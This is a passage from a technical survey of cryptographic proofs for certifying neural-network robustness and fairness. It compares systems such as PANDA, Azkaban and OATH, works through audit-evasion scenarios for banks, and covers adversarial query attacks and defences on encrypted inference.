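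PANDA therefore treats both situations alike. With $u$ for the upper end of the interval, $z_2$ for the right tangency point, $h$ for the line and $\sigma$ for the curve, the bank proves that

$$(u - z_2)\,\big(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

If $z_2$ lies inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve there to pass the check. In the example, the factors are −0.281 and −0.022, so the product is positive and the line passes the check. The verifier learns that the product isn't negative but doesn't learn the signs of the factors. The left tangency point doesn't need this product, because CROWN's upper lines are never below the curve there, even when the point is outside the interval. For lower lines, the product is needed at the left point instead of the right.

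This test rejects some valid lines. The line $0.8z + 0.1$ is also above the curve from −1 to 0.2, but it is still above the curve at 0.481, which makes the product negative. Zhong and colleagues prove that the test accepts every line CROWN chooses and, in exact arithmetic, rejects every invalid line.

### The check for ReLU

ReLU is convex, so a line that joins two points of its graph never drops below the graph between them. The bank therefore only needs to prove that the upper line meets ReLU at both ends of the interval. For the lower line, it proves that the intercept is 0 and that the slope $a$ satisfies $a(a-1) = 0$, so the slope is 0 or 1. Both give a valid lower bound, and the verifier doesn't learn which slope the bank used.

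Replacing that equation with a range proof lets the bank use any slope from 0 to 1. This helps because the best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the two-neuron loan network used to explain CROWN, the lower bound on the margin is 0 with a slope of 1, −0.5 with a slope of 0, and 0.25 with a slope of 0.75. The bank can try hundreds of slopes in the clear and prove only the best bound.

### Proof times and sizes

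Zhong and colleagues ran each proof on one processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. The table's layer counts include the output layer, so the largest digit networks have three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The last column gives the average difference between PANDA's final bound and CROWN's.

| Network | Activation | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | CROWN alone | Difference in bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
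| MNIST, 2 × 20 | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s | 0.03% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s | −0.01% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s | 2.48% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s | 6.33% |
| Medical queries, 2 × 128 | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s | −0.05% |
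| Lunar lander, 3 × 64 | ReLU | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 0.00008 s | −0.09% |
| Adult, 8 and 2 neurons | ReLU | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB | 0.000014 s | −12.60% |

Proving time grows slowly at first as networks get larger. A three-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer has more than 100 times as many weights as one with 20, but its proofs take only 2.4 times as long. Table lookups account for 97% of the time on the small network and 62% on the large one. Matrix products, which dominate CROWN itself, take 8% on the large network. Sigmoid and tanh networks need more lookups per neuron, so their proofs take 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as those for ReLU networks.

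Each proof covers one record and takes 226 seconds, so a bank that makes a million decisions a year would need about seven cores running all year to certify every decision, provided CROWN can certify them.

On the medical benchmark, where a network classifies patients' questions as high or low risk, CROWN certified 54 of the 100 claims tested. On a similar benchmark, where the network distinguishes text written by robots from text written by people, CROWN certified only 3. Networks process text as lists of numbers, so these certificates cover a box of nearby lists. They don't show whether a text with a typo or a synonym swapped in stays inside the box.

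For the digit networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhong and colleagues put the running time at roughly 100 to 1,000 times that of plain CROWN for the prover and 20 to 50 times for the verifier. PANDA lets a verifier check the bound without the weights, but a verifier who had them could run CROWN in much less time than it takes to check the proof.

Proofs of ordinary predictions now have a lower relative overhead than proofs of robustness. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a language model and prove that each response came from it, but not that the model is robust. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The baselines differ, because the overhead of robustness proofs is relative to running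 CROWN, which takes much longer than making one prediction.

### PANDA and FairProof on the same network

Both systems can handle the Adult network with eight and two hidden neurons. Zhong and colleagues ran them on the same type of processor.

| | PANDA | FairProof |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 34.9 s | 66.0 s, of which 9.2 s before the query |
| Verifying | 1.21 s | 0.02 s |
| Proof size | 4 MB | 19 KB |

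The comparison uses a single record. FairProof's time depends on how many walls its search crosses, so another record could give a very different ratio. PANDA also used only 8-bit numbers here, compared with 14-bit numbers elsewhere, and its bound was off by 12.6%. The FairProof team never released the code for the set-up phase, so Zhong and colleagues wrote their own version and checked it against the released example.

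PANDA was much faster than FairProof on larger networks. It took 23 seconds for the smallest digit network, which has 20 hidden neurons, and 43 seconds for a network with a second hidden layer of 20 neurons. For the first network, FairProof's set-up took 32 minutes. Of five proofs, four were still unfinished after an hour and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB. For the second network, FairProof's set-up didn't finish in 12 hours.

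FairProof gives the exact distance to the decision boundary in some cases where CROWN gives only a conservative bound, and its proofs are about 200 times smaller. A bank might reasonably prefer FairProof for a network of ten neurons.

### What PANDA leaves visible

The record and the radius are public, so PANDA, unlike SecureCROWN, doesn't suit a client who wants to hide the record from the bank.

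PANDA also reveals the number and size of the layers, unless the bank disguises them with dummy neurons. In *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for proofs of ordinary predictions. They point out that existing systems for convolutional networks reveal the whole architecture, including the kernel sizes. Nobody has yet hidden the architecture in a proof that uses CROWN bounds, and this looks hard because the layers determine which steps the proof must contain.

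The implementation behind all these timings doesn't hide the weights either. Zhong and colleagues built it from simpler versions of the cryptographic components that lack the zero-knowledge property, and warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They expect the full versions to increase the proving time by a small constant factor, so the 5-minute figure is probably a close estimate of what a private system would achieve.

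### When rounding makes a proof unsound

PANDA proves only that the bank ran a rounded version of CROWN correctly, so if rounding makes a bound too tight, the verifier can accept a valid proof of a false claim.

PANDA rounds down whenever it changes the scale of a number, which is safe for a lower bound but not for an upper one. Robustness requires an upper bound of at most 0 on a rival's lead. At a scale of 100, an upper bound of 0.004 rounds down to 0 and passes, although the rival might be ahead by 0.004.

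The actual scales are finer. With 14 bits, a matrix with entries between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.0001. But SecureCROWN's steps are several thousand times smaller, and errors from one layer carry over to the next. Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh add further errors because they list only some points of the curve. This may be why the bounds for those networks differ more from CROWN's.

In the experiments, PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified, which Zhong and colleagues present as evidence that quantization does little damage. But they gave PANDA no claims that CROWN had failed to certify, so the tests could detect missed certificates but not false ones. Running PANDA on the 46 medical claims and 97 robot-detection claims that CROWN failed to certify would have tested soundness better.

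Tests on honestly trained networks would still be weak evidence about a dishonest bank's network. Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, warns against assuming that a computation is nearly right because each layer is. If one layer is off by 0.001 and the next multiplies by 1,000, the output is off by 1. PANDA fixes the result of every rounding step, so the bank can't choose the errors individually. But the bank chooses the weights, and it could look for ones whose rounding errors favor the claim it wants to prove. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established soundness even for the quantized network, let alone the original one.

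### Azkaban: counting the rounding errors

Das, Baluta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Azkaban* that earlier zero-knowledge certification protocols overlooked this gap. The gap is wider in such proofs than in ordinary software because scaled-integer arithmetic loses more precision than floating-point. Their system, Azkaban, includes the rounding errors in the proof.

Azkaban proves an abstract interpretation of the network, which is a single run of the network on a simple shape containing all the allowed inputs. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses zonotopes, the shapes from an existing analysis called DeepZono. A zonotope describes each value as a center plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1.

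In the loan network, the record is (1, 0) and each feature may change by up to 1, so $x_1 = 1 + e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. The hidden neurons receive $1 + e_1 + e_2$ and $1 + e_1 - e_2$, both between −1 and 3. On that interval, ReLU lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. The analysis replaces it with the line halfway between them and adds a new unknown for the leftover uncertainty:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = 0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

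The margin for "approve", $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2.5$, then becomes

$$2.5 + 1.5\,e_2 + 0.375\,e_3 - 0.375\,e_4.$$

Its lowest possible value is 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25, the same as CROWN's bound with equal slopes. Unlike CROWN, the analysis goes through the network only once, from input to output, but it has to keep track of a growing list of unknowns.

Suppose the proof works at a scale of 100, where 0.375 becomes 37.5, which isn't a whole number. Rounding it down to 37 gives a margin of 250 − 150 − 37 − 37 = 26, or 0.26, which is higher than the correct bound. Interval arithmetic stores 0.375 as "between 37 and 38" and uses whichever end is worse for the claim. This gives 250 − 150 − 38 − 38 = 24, or 0.24, which is slightly too low but can't lead to a false certificate.

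Das and colleagues designed versions of this arithmetic for the modular numbers of zero-knowledge proofs, with special methods for inner products and division. As in PANDA, they hide which case applies at each activation, since that could reveal something about the weights. Azkaban supports convolutional networks as well as fully connected ones.

Das and colleagues report that Azkaban proves individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the previous best system and handles much larger models. The previous system is presumably FairProof, and PANDA was only twice as fast as FairProof on the Adult network. These comparisons don't show that Azkaban is faster than PANDA, because FairProof's proving time varies so much between records and networks. Zhong and colleagues say that PANDA proves faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs.

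A bank that wants to reassure customers about an honestly trained model may care more about PANDA's speed than about Azkaban's treatment of rounding. A regulator who suspects the bank of wanting a false certificate has good reason to insist on that treatment, even if the proof takes longer. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding Azkaban's interval analysis to PANDA. Like other corrections for rounding, this would widen the bounds and probably rule out some true certificates.

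### Proofs from random samples

A less computationally demanding option is to prove ordinary predictions at random points near the record. Han (2025) does this in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, an undergraduate thesis, to avoid the exponential search behind FairProof. The points come from verifiable randomness, so the bank can't choose points where it knows the answer holds. On small synthetic networks, the proofs could be used to distinguish fair models from unfair ones, and verification took constant time.

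Such a proof works with any network the bank can run inside a zero-knowledge proof, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. If the model gives the same answer at 1,000 random points, a verifier can be 95% confident that it gives that answer on at least 99.7% of the box. Robustness requires 100%, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random.

In the loan network, if each feature may change by up to 1.3, the model rejects about 0.8% of the box, a thin strip along one edge. A sample of 100 random points would miss the strip 45% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly find it, but a network with hundreds of inputs can have adversarial regions that fill a far smaller share of the box. Neither PANDA nor Azkaban would certify this record at that radius, because no valid lower bound on the margin can be positive when the box contains a rejected applicant.

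## Measuring group fairness over secret data and live queries

FairZK's bound on the gap between two groups is very loose, so a regulator may prefer to measure the gap directly by counting approvals in each group. This requires knowing each applicant's group. Applicants may not want to tell a lender their ethnicity, and companies often have no record of it. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*, an audit under a New York City law, relied on inferred labels for sex and race. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)*, which covers a tool that processes webcam images of job candidates, used public test data because the candidates' self-declared labels were unavailable.

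Errors in group labels tend to make unfairness look smaller than it is. Suppose a bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size, and a random fifth of the labels in each group are wrong. Each labelled group then mixes members of both, and the approval rates become 58% and 52%, so the audit finds a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

### What EU law allows

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk AI systems process "special categories" of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) created the article, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. *Using sensitive data to de-bias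 AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analyses the older provision, Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers companies that use such systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems, but it does not oblige anyone in this wider group to look for bias.

A bank that relies on the article has to meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
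- The bank limits re-use of the data, controls access and applies state-of-the-art privacy-preserving measures.
- Other parties do not receive or access the data.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. The main duties for high-risk systems, which can include credit scoring, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

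The ban on access by other parties means a bank can't send an auditor a list of its applicants' ethnicities. Cryptography could help, but the article leaves unclear whether sending a secret share or a commitment counts as transmitting the data. One share reveals nothing, but two can be combined to recover the data, so lawyers could argue either way.

In *P2NIA* (2025), the company instead gives the auditor a synthetic dataset generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to hide any one person's contribution. The auditor can then measure fairness without asking the company further questions, but has to trust that the company started from genuine records.

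### Training a fair model without seeing anyone's group

Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes a dilemma that discrimination law can create for lenders. A lender should not consider a sensitive attribute if it wants to avoid disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of that attribute. But someone has to examine the attribute to avoid disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another.

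*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with secret sharing. Each applicant sends the bank their non-sensitive features unencrypted but splits the sensitive attribute into two shares, one for the bank and one for a regulator. Suppose the bank has approved three applicants, the sensitive attribute is 1 for members of the minority, and sums are taken modulo 100.

| | Bank's share | Regulator's share | Hidden value |
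|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 37 | 64 | 1 |
| Second applicant | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Third applicant | 5 | 96 | 1 |
| Sum | 24 | 78 | 2 |

The bank and the regulator exchange only their sums. They learn that two of the three approved applicants belong to the minority, but not which two. In this simple version, the regulator also sees who was approved. Hiding the approvals requires multiplying secret-shared values, as in the earlier 7 × 6 example.

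The same idea lets the regulator check an existing model, train a fair model jointly with the bank, and later verify that a decision came from that model. The regulator does not see the model. The trained model is a logistic regression, and the training extends SecureML, an earlier protocol for training on secret-shared data.

As with all secret sharing, the bank and the regulator must not combine their shares. *Blind Justice* hides what applicants declare about themselves, but not what the bank can infer from features such as a postcode.

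### Auditing a secret model on secret records

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides more, revealing only a fairness statistic. The bank enters its model and an investigator enters test records with group labels. They run the model on the records under secure computation and keep the predictions secret. The two sides can run the protocol themselves or, in a three-party version, give secret shares of their inputs to cloud servers that must not collude.

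The PrivFair software library supports demographic parity and three other measures. Subgroup accuracy is the share of correct predictions in each group. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and equalized odds also compares them among people who would default. Computing these three measures requires knowing who would repay, which a bank never finds out about the applicants it rejects.

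Pentyala and colleagues demonstrated the library on logistic regression and convolutional networks. It can work with any model that has a secure prediction protocol, but it must run that protocol once per test record. Baranski cites 560 megabytes of traffic per run for ResNet-32, so a test set of 10,000 images would require 5.6 terabytes.

The bank never sees the test records, so it can't prepare for them. This matters because a provider who knows the audit data can get a model certified as over 99% accurate when its accuracy on fresh data is below 30% (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*).

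Later systems produce results that are easier to check. *Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel, 2023) proposes audits that are both private and verifiable. AudiFair, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, is also fast. Masserova and colleagues report that it takes 42 seconds to produce the proof and 2 seconds to check it for a model made of 100 small decision trees and a dataset of 10,000 records.

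### How OATH audits real decisions

A certificate based on a fixed test set can mislead if the bank's applicants change or if the bank answers customers with a different model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, by Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, addresses both problems by auditing the decisions customers receive. Their system, OATH, involves a client, a bank and an auditor, and has three phases.

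**Certification.** The bank trains any model that gives each applicant a score, then chooses a cutoff for each group so that the groups' approval rates are close. It commits to the model, the cutoffs and a dataset of its choice, and proves in zero knowledge that the gap in approval rates on that dataset is below a public threshold $\theta$. The bank could pick a misleading dataset, but the later audit would expose a model that is unfair to real customers.

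**Service.** The client and the bank first jointly generate random coins, which the model uses if its decisions involve chance. The client sends the bank a signed record, and the bank returns a signed decision. The client then hashes the record, the coins and the decision together and sends the hash to the auditor. The hash is a commitment, and it reveals nothing about the record as long as there are too many possible coins for the auditor to try them all.

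**Audit.** The bank commits to all the records and decisions and proves that the gap across all of them is at most $\theta$. The auditor then picks $\nu$ records at random from each group, and the bank proves that each one's decision came from the certified model and that the record matches the client's hash. Clients don't have to take part in the audit.

OATH hides the records from the auditor but not from the bank, so it does not provide private inference. The bank also has to know each applicant's group, because it applies a separate cutoff to each one. A man and a woman with the same score can therefore get different decisions, which is the kind of disparate treatment that *Blind Justice* is designed to avoid. The proofs would also work with a single cutoff if the model's gap is small enough without adjustment.

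### Counting hidden approvals

To count approvals without showing them to the auditor, OATH attaches a tag to each hidden value. Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, give the formula as

$$M = K + \Delta \cdot x.$$

The bank holds each value $x$ and its tag $M$. The auditor holds a key $K$ for each value and a secret number $\Delta$ that is the same for all values.

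Suppose all sums wrap at 101 and $\Delta = 17$. The bank has approved two applicants, recorded as two hidden 1s. The auditor's keys are 40 and 25, so the bank's tags are 57 and 42. To prove that there were two approvals, the bank announces the total, 2, and the sum of the tags, 99. The auditor adds the keys to get 65 and checks that 65 + 17 · 2 = 99. To claim three approvals, the bank would need the tag 65 + 17 · 3 = 116, which wraps to 15, but the bank can't compute this tag without knowing $\Delta$. It could guess, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess would almost certainly fail.

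In the real audit, the bank proves only that the gap between the two rates is no larger than $\theta$, and doesn't reveal the number of approvals.

### Why a small sample is enough

The bank could falsify records before committing to them, so the audit needs the random checks. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the bank's false records change the gap. *OATH* proves that the auditor catches the bank with probability at least

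$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

To see why, suppose the bank changes only decisions. Changing one decision in a group of $N$ people moves the group's approval rate by $1/N$. If the gap moves by $\varepsilon$, the shares of false decisions in the two groups must add up to at least $\varepsilon$, so at least one group's share is at least $\varepsilon/2$. Each check in that group misses the false decisions with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$, and all $\nu$ checks must miss them for the bank to go undetected.

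Franzese and colleagues use 3,800 checks per group. With that many checks, a bank that changes the gap by 1 percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that changes it by a quarter of a point has a less than 1% chance. The required number of checks does not depend on the number of customers.

The auditor has to sample each group separately. If a minority made up 1% of applicants, 7,600 checks spread over all applicants would include only about 76 of its members, so a bank that falsified 1% of the minority's decisions would go undetected almost half the time.

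### How long it takes

Franzese and colleagues ran OATH on a laptop that simulated all the parties. With logistic regression, certification took up to 157 seconds, answering a query about 0.23 seconds, and the audit about 83 minutes. Matching records with the clients' hashes took up most of the audit time.

The table compares OATH with having a bank prove every answer correct while the client waits. It assumes a million queries, and the OATH figures are estimates that use Mystique, an existing proof system for neural networks.

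| Image network | Parameters | Proving every answer | OATH, while the client waits | OATH, offline, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 5.9 s | 0.23 s | 0.12 s |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 333 s | 0.23 s | 6.1 s |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 535 s | 0.23 s | 9.7 s |

Averaged over a million queries, OATH takes 9.7 seconds per query, or 112 days of computing in total. More than half of that time is spent in the first phase, when the bank proves a prediction for each of the 10,358 records in its dataset, at 535 seconds each. Proving the answer to every query would take 17 years. OATH works with any proof system for predictions, so a bank could speed it up by replacing Mystique with a faster one.

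### Shifting populations and switched models

Suppose the bank's model has a gap of 2 points when the bank certifies it. The bank then opens branches in a new region, and the gap among its customers rises to 7 points. A certificate based on the old data would still be valid, but the bank would fail an OATH audit with a threshold of 5 points.

The audit finds the problem only after customers have received their decisions, and it averages the gap over the whole period. A gap of 10 points against women in the first half of the year and 2 points in their favour in the second could average 4 points over the year and pass. Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, treat fairness as a property to monitor continuously, with biases that may change over time. Shorter audit periods would help, but each would contain fewer decisions.

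OATH detects that a bank has switched models if the new model's decisions differ often enough to affect the gap, but it gives an individual customer little protection. If the bank used another model for one person in a group of 500,000, there would be a 0.8% chance that 3,800 checks included that person. FairProof avoids this weakness because every customer receives a proof.

### A small audit

Suppose the regulator allows a 5-point gap and the bank decides 10,000 applications in a year. It approves 4,800 of 8,000 men (60%) and 1,120 of 2,000 women (56%). The audit counts every decision, so the 4-point gap is exact for that year, and the bank passes.

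The regulator may also want to know how the model would treat future applicants from the same population. For that question, this year's applicants are only a sample, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \cdot 0.40}{8000} + \frac{0.56 \cdot 0.44}{2000}} \approx 0.0124.$$

The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 2.4 points, or from 1.6 to 6.4, so the long-run gap could well be above 5. With the same approval rates, the audit would need about 59,000 applications to bring the upper end down to 5. An honest bank with a long-run gap of 4 points will also fail about one yearly audit in five by chance.

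The auditor can't compute this interval, because OATH reveals the sizes of the groups but not the approval rates. The auditor knows only that the measured gap is at most 5 points, and so can be 95% confident that the long-run gap is below about 7.1 points. The regulator would have to set $\theta$ at about 2.9 points to be equally confident that the long-run gap is below 5.

Suppose the bank really approved only 1,060 of the women (53%), a gap of 7 points. To pass, it could report 40 rejected women as approved. If the auditor checks 200 women, the chance of missing all 40 is about 1.4%. The theorem's upper bound on this chance is 13%, so it is cautious in this case.

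### Moving applicants to the other group

The bank could instead report 58 rejected women as rejected men. This raises the women's approval rate to 54.6% and slightly lowers the men's, so the gap drops just below 5 points. The false records are among 8,058 records reported as men's, and 200 checks in that group miss all of them about 23% of the time, which is more than the 13% the theorem allows.

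The proof in the 2024 version of *OATH* treats false group labels only as a change in group sizes. It doesn't account for the fact that records moved from a small group to a large one become a tiny share of the large group. If the minority group makes up 1% of the records and has an approval rate of 50%, a bank could change the gap by 1 percentage point this way and escape detection in 3,800 checks per group about 47% of the time, instead of 5 times in a billion.

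The auditor could prevent this by checking the group label of every record, not just those in the sample. In the version of OATH that Rathi and colleagues describe, clients commit to their sensitive attributes as well as their queries, and the audit checks the attribute values, which is enough to prevent the problem if the check covers every record.

### Fair rates with unfair decisions

Rathi and colleagues point out that a lender can pass the audit by approving equal shares of applicants from two groups, even if it picks the most creditworthy from one and the least creditworthy from the other.

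Two tests extend OATH to individual fairness. One compares every pair of clients and fails if any two similar clients got different decisions. With 10,000 clients there are about 50 million pairs, and a bank with that many applicants will almost certainly have two similar applicants on opposite sides of its cutoff, so the test would fail nearly every large lender, whatever its intentions.

The other test copies each record, changes only the sensitive attribute in the copy, and requires the same decision for both. This takes one extra prediction per client, and applicants near a shared cutoff don't affect the result. But a bank that uses OATH's separate cutoffs would fail the test whenever an applicant's score was between those cutoffs.

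### False answers, fake clients and missing hashes

OATH assumes that clients tell the truth about themselves and relies on outside mechanisms, such as legal penalties, to enforce this. Separate cutoffs make this assumption harder to defend. If the bank uses a lower cutoff for women, a man just below the men's cutoff could get a loan by claiming to be a woman.

It also assumes that the bank can't create fake clients. In the example with the 7-point gap, the bank could invent 89 women whose records its model approves. The gap would fall just below 5 points, and every check would pass, because the model did approve these records and the hashes would match. The auditor needs an independent way to confirm that clients are real people.

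A real client could collude with the bank by sending the auditor a hash of a false record. Franzese and colleagues assume that no parties collude, and argue that severe legal penalties deter companies and regulators from doing so. That argument is weaker for a client whom the bank offers a cheaper loan.

Clients can also damage an audit by not sending their hashes to the auditor. A rejected applicant has little reason to send one, and without it the auditor can't check the bank's record of that decision. If the audit left out such records and 73 of the rejected women sent no hash, the 7-point gap would again fall just below 5. Software could send the hashes automatically, but if the bank supplies that software, it could make the software drop some of them. An auditor would therefore want an independent count of applications, and would have to treat missing hashes as possible rejections.

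## Hostile clients and what certified answers reveal

A client who lies to OATH can distort an audit. Clients of a private inference service can also attack the bank, using ordinary queries to copy its model or to find a record that the model misjudges. A bank that can read its queries has some chance of noticing, because a thousand nearly identical applications from one account look odd. Under FHE, nearly identical records become ciphertexts that look unrelated, so the bank can only count the queries.

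Stronger cryptography would not solve this, because these attacks use only inputs and outputs. A protocol that withstands malicious parties ensures that the client learns only the agreed output, but the client still chooses the input.

A fraudster can use encrypted queries to search in private for a false record that the model approves, then submit it where the answer counts, such as on the bank's ordinary application form. The queries alone don't fool the bank, because only the client can decrypt the answers.

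### Adding noise to the scores

In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) assume a semi-honest server and malicious clients. They argue that a server belongs to one company with access controls and a reputation to lose, while there are many clients and only one has to be malicious for an attack to occur.

The attack they study works when the client receives the logits. The attacker changes an input slightly, keeps the change if it lowers the score of the correct class, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, their version made an undefended network return a class of the attacker's choice for 94% of images, using an average of about 200 queries per image. The best earlier method they tested reached 74% with about 300 queries.

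As a defence, the bank adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to the encrypted logits. If a change to the input really moves a score by $A$, the noise makes it appear to move the other way with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|A|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For $A = 0.05$ this is 36%, so the attacker often keeps the wrong change. An honest client loses little, because if the top class leads the runner-up by 0.5, the noise reverses their order only about once in 5,000 queries, and Xue and colleagues report that most leads on CIFAR-10 are larger.

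The table shows the share of attacks that failed on CIFAR-10. Attackers used about 300 queries per image for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, and about 200 for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class.

| Defence | Accuracy | Targeted attacks that failed | Untargeted attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Training on attacked images | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
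| RobPI, noise on the logits | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| RobPI, with noise in training too | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

Adding noise to the input is a weak defense because the polynomial activations in encrypted networks shrink the noise before it reaches the output. On a set of retinal scans, the full version of RobPI stopped 88.7% of targeted attacks and 66.4% of untargeted ones.

The headline figure of 91.9% is for targeted attacks. If a bank's model can only answer "approve" or "reject", any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, so the 63.4% figure is probably the better guide for a bank.

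None of this protection is certified. The formula gives the chance of misleading one comparison but does not bound what an attacker can achieve in total, and inputs that fool the network still exist. An attacker can also reduce the noise by sending each query several times and averaging the answers. When Xue and colleagues tried this with three copies of each query, the share of targeted attacks that failed dropped from 91.9% to 83.5%. With five copies it rose to 92.0%, but only because the attacker was still limited to 300 queries. Averaging 100 copies would cut the noise to 0.01 and the 36% in the example to about 0.02%.

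Xue and colleagues suggest noise with a non-zero mean as a remedy, which brought the figure back to 90.7% in their test. It is unclear why this should work, because the attack depends on the difference between two answers, and a constant shift in both cancels out. Adding the noise one layer earlier gave 85.8% and lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points. Limiting queries per client seems to matter at least as much as the noise.

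### What each output gives away

The outputs of the systems discussed so far differ in how much they tell a client about the model near a record.

| Output | What the client learns |
|---|---|
| All logits | The exact score of every class, and so the effect of any small change |
| SecureCROWN's margin | At a small radius, almost exactly the difference between two scores |
| Phoenix's vote count | Roughly what share of the noisy copies got the leading class |
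| Certified radius | A distance within which the answer cannot change |
| Class label | Which side of the decision boundary the record is on |
| Abstention | That the record is probably near the boundary |

Suppose the bank's model is a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant. A client who sees the score can work out every weight from 21 queries. If the client sees only "approve" or "reject", they can search for the cutoff between an approved query and a rejected one. Halving that interval ten times locates one point on the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval's original length, and 20 such points determine the whole boundary. This takes about 200 queries, so returning only labels slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

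This difference is part of Jovanović and colleagues' case for running argmax on the server. They add that converting the logits to probabilities first gives no meaningful protection. The ratio of two probabilities still reveals the difference between the two logits.

Phoenix weakens their argument because it returns a vote count as well as a label. On MNIST, 120 votes out of 128 correspond to an estimated radius of about 0.77, and 112 votes to about 0.58. A client can therefore tell roughly whether a change to the image moved it towards the boundary. The count varies by about three votes from run to run. Like RobPI's noise, this variation hides small movements, but a client can average it out by repeating queries. Phoenix's slowness offers some protection for now, since 300 queries at 15 minutes each take about three days.

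When Phoenix abstains, its output also reveals the guessed class and how far the vote fell short. Jovanović and colleagues left out an extra sign evaluation that would hide both. With it, the client would get a 1 in the slot of a guaranteed class, or all zeros if the test failed.

A certified radius can help an attacker in two ways. Changes smaller than the radius can't work, so the attacker can skip them. And once the attacker has found an input that the model gets wrong, the radius around that input shows how far they can move back towards the original with the model still getting it wrong. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses both ideas. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. The attacker could also compute the model's derivatives, which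 Phoenix's clients can't, so certified radii may be less useful for attacking an encrypted service.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares strictly confidential. A private inference service that gives clients a radius can't follow this advice. Only the client can decrypt the result, so the bank can't keep the radius for its own use or show it only to clients it trusts.

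### Privacy from robustness

Outputs can also reveal something about the client. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a certain profile only if they earn more than 50,000. Anyone who knows this rule and an applicant's profile can infer that she earns more than 50,000 if they learn she was approved. Encryption hides her record from the bank, but it doesn't hide what the decrypted answer implies.

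*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this leak with a robustness certificate. If every record in a region gets the same answer, the answer can't reveal which of them the client sent. A record $x$ has $(R, \alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the model is locally robust at $x$ within distance $R$. Randomized smoothing already guarantees this.

To turn this into a statement about privacy, Jin and colleagues imagine an observer who picks any $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$. A coin toss decides which of the two records goes to the model, and the observer has to guess which it was from the answer. If both records get the same answer, the observer can only guess at random. If they don't, the observer may always be right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

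$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2},$$

or 50.5% for $\alpha = 0.01$.

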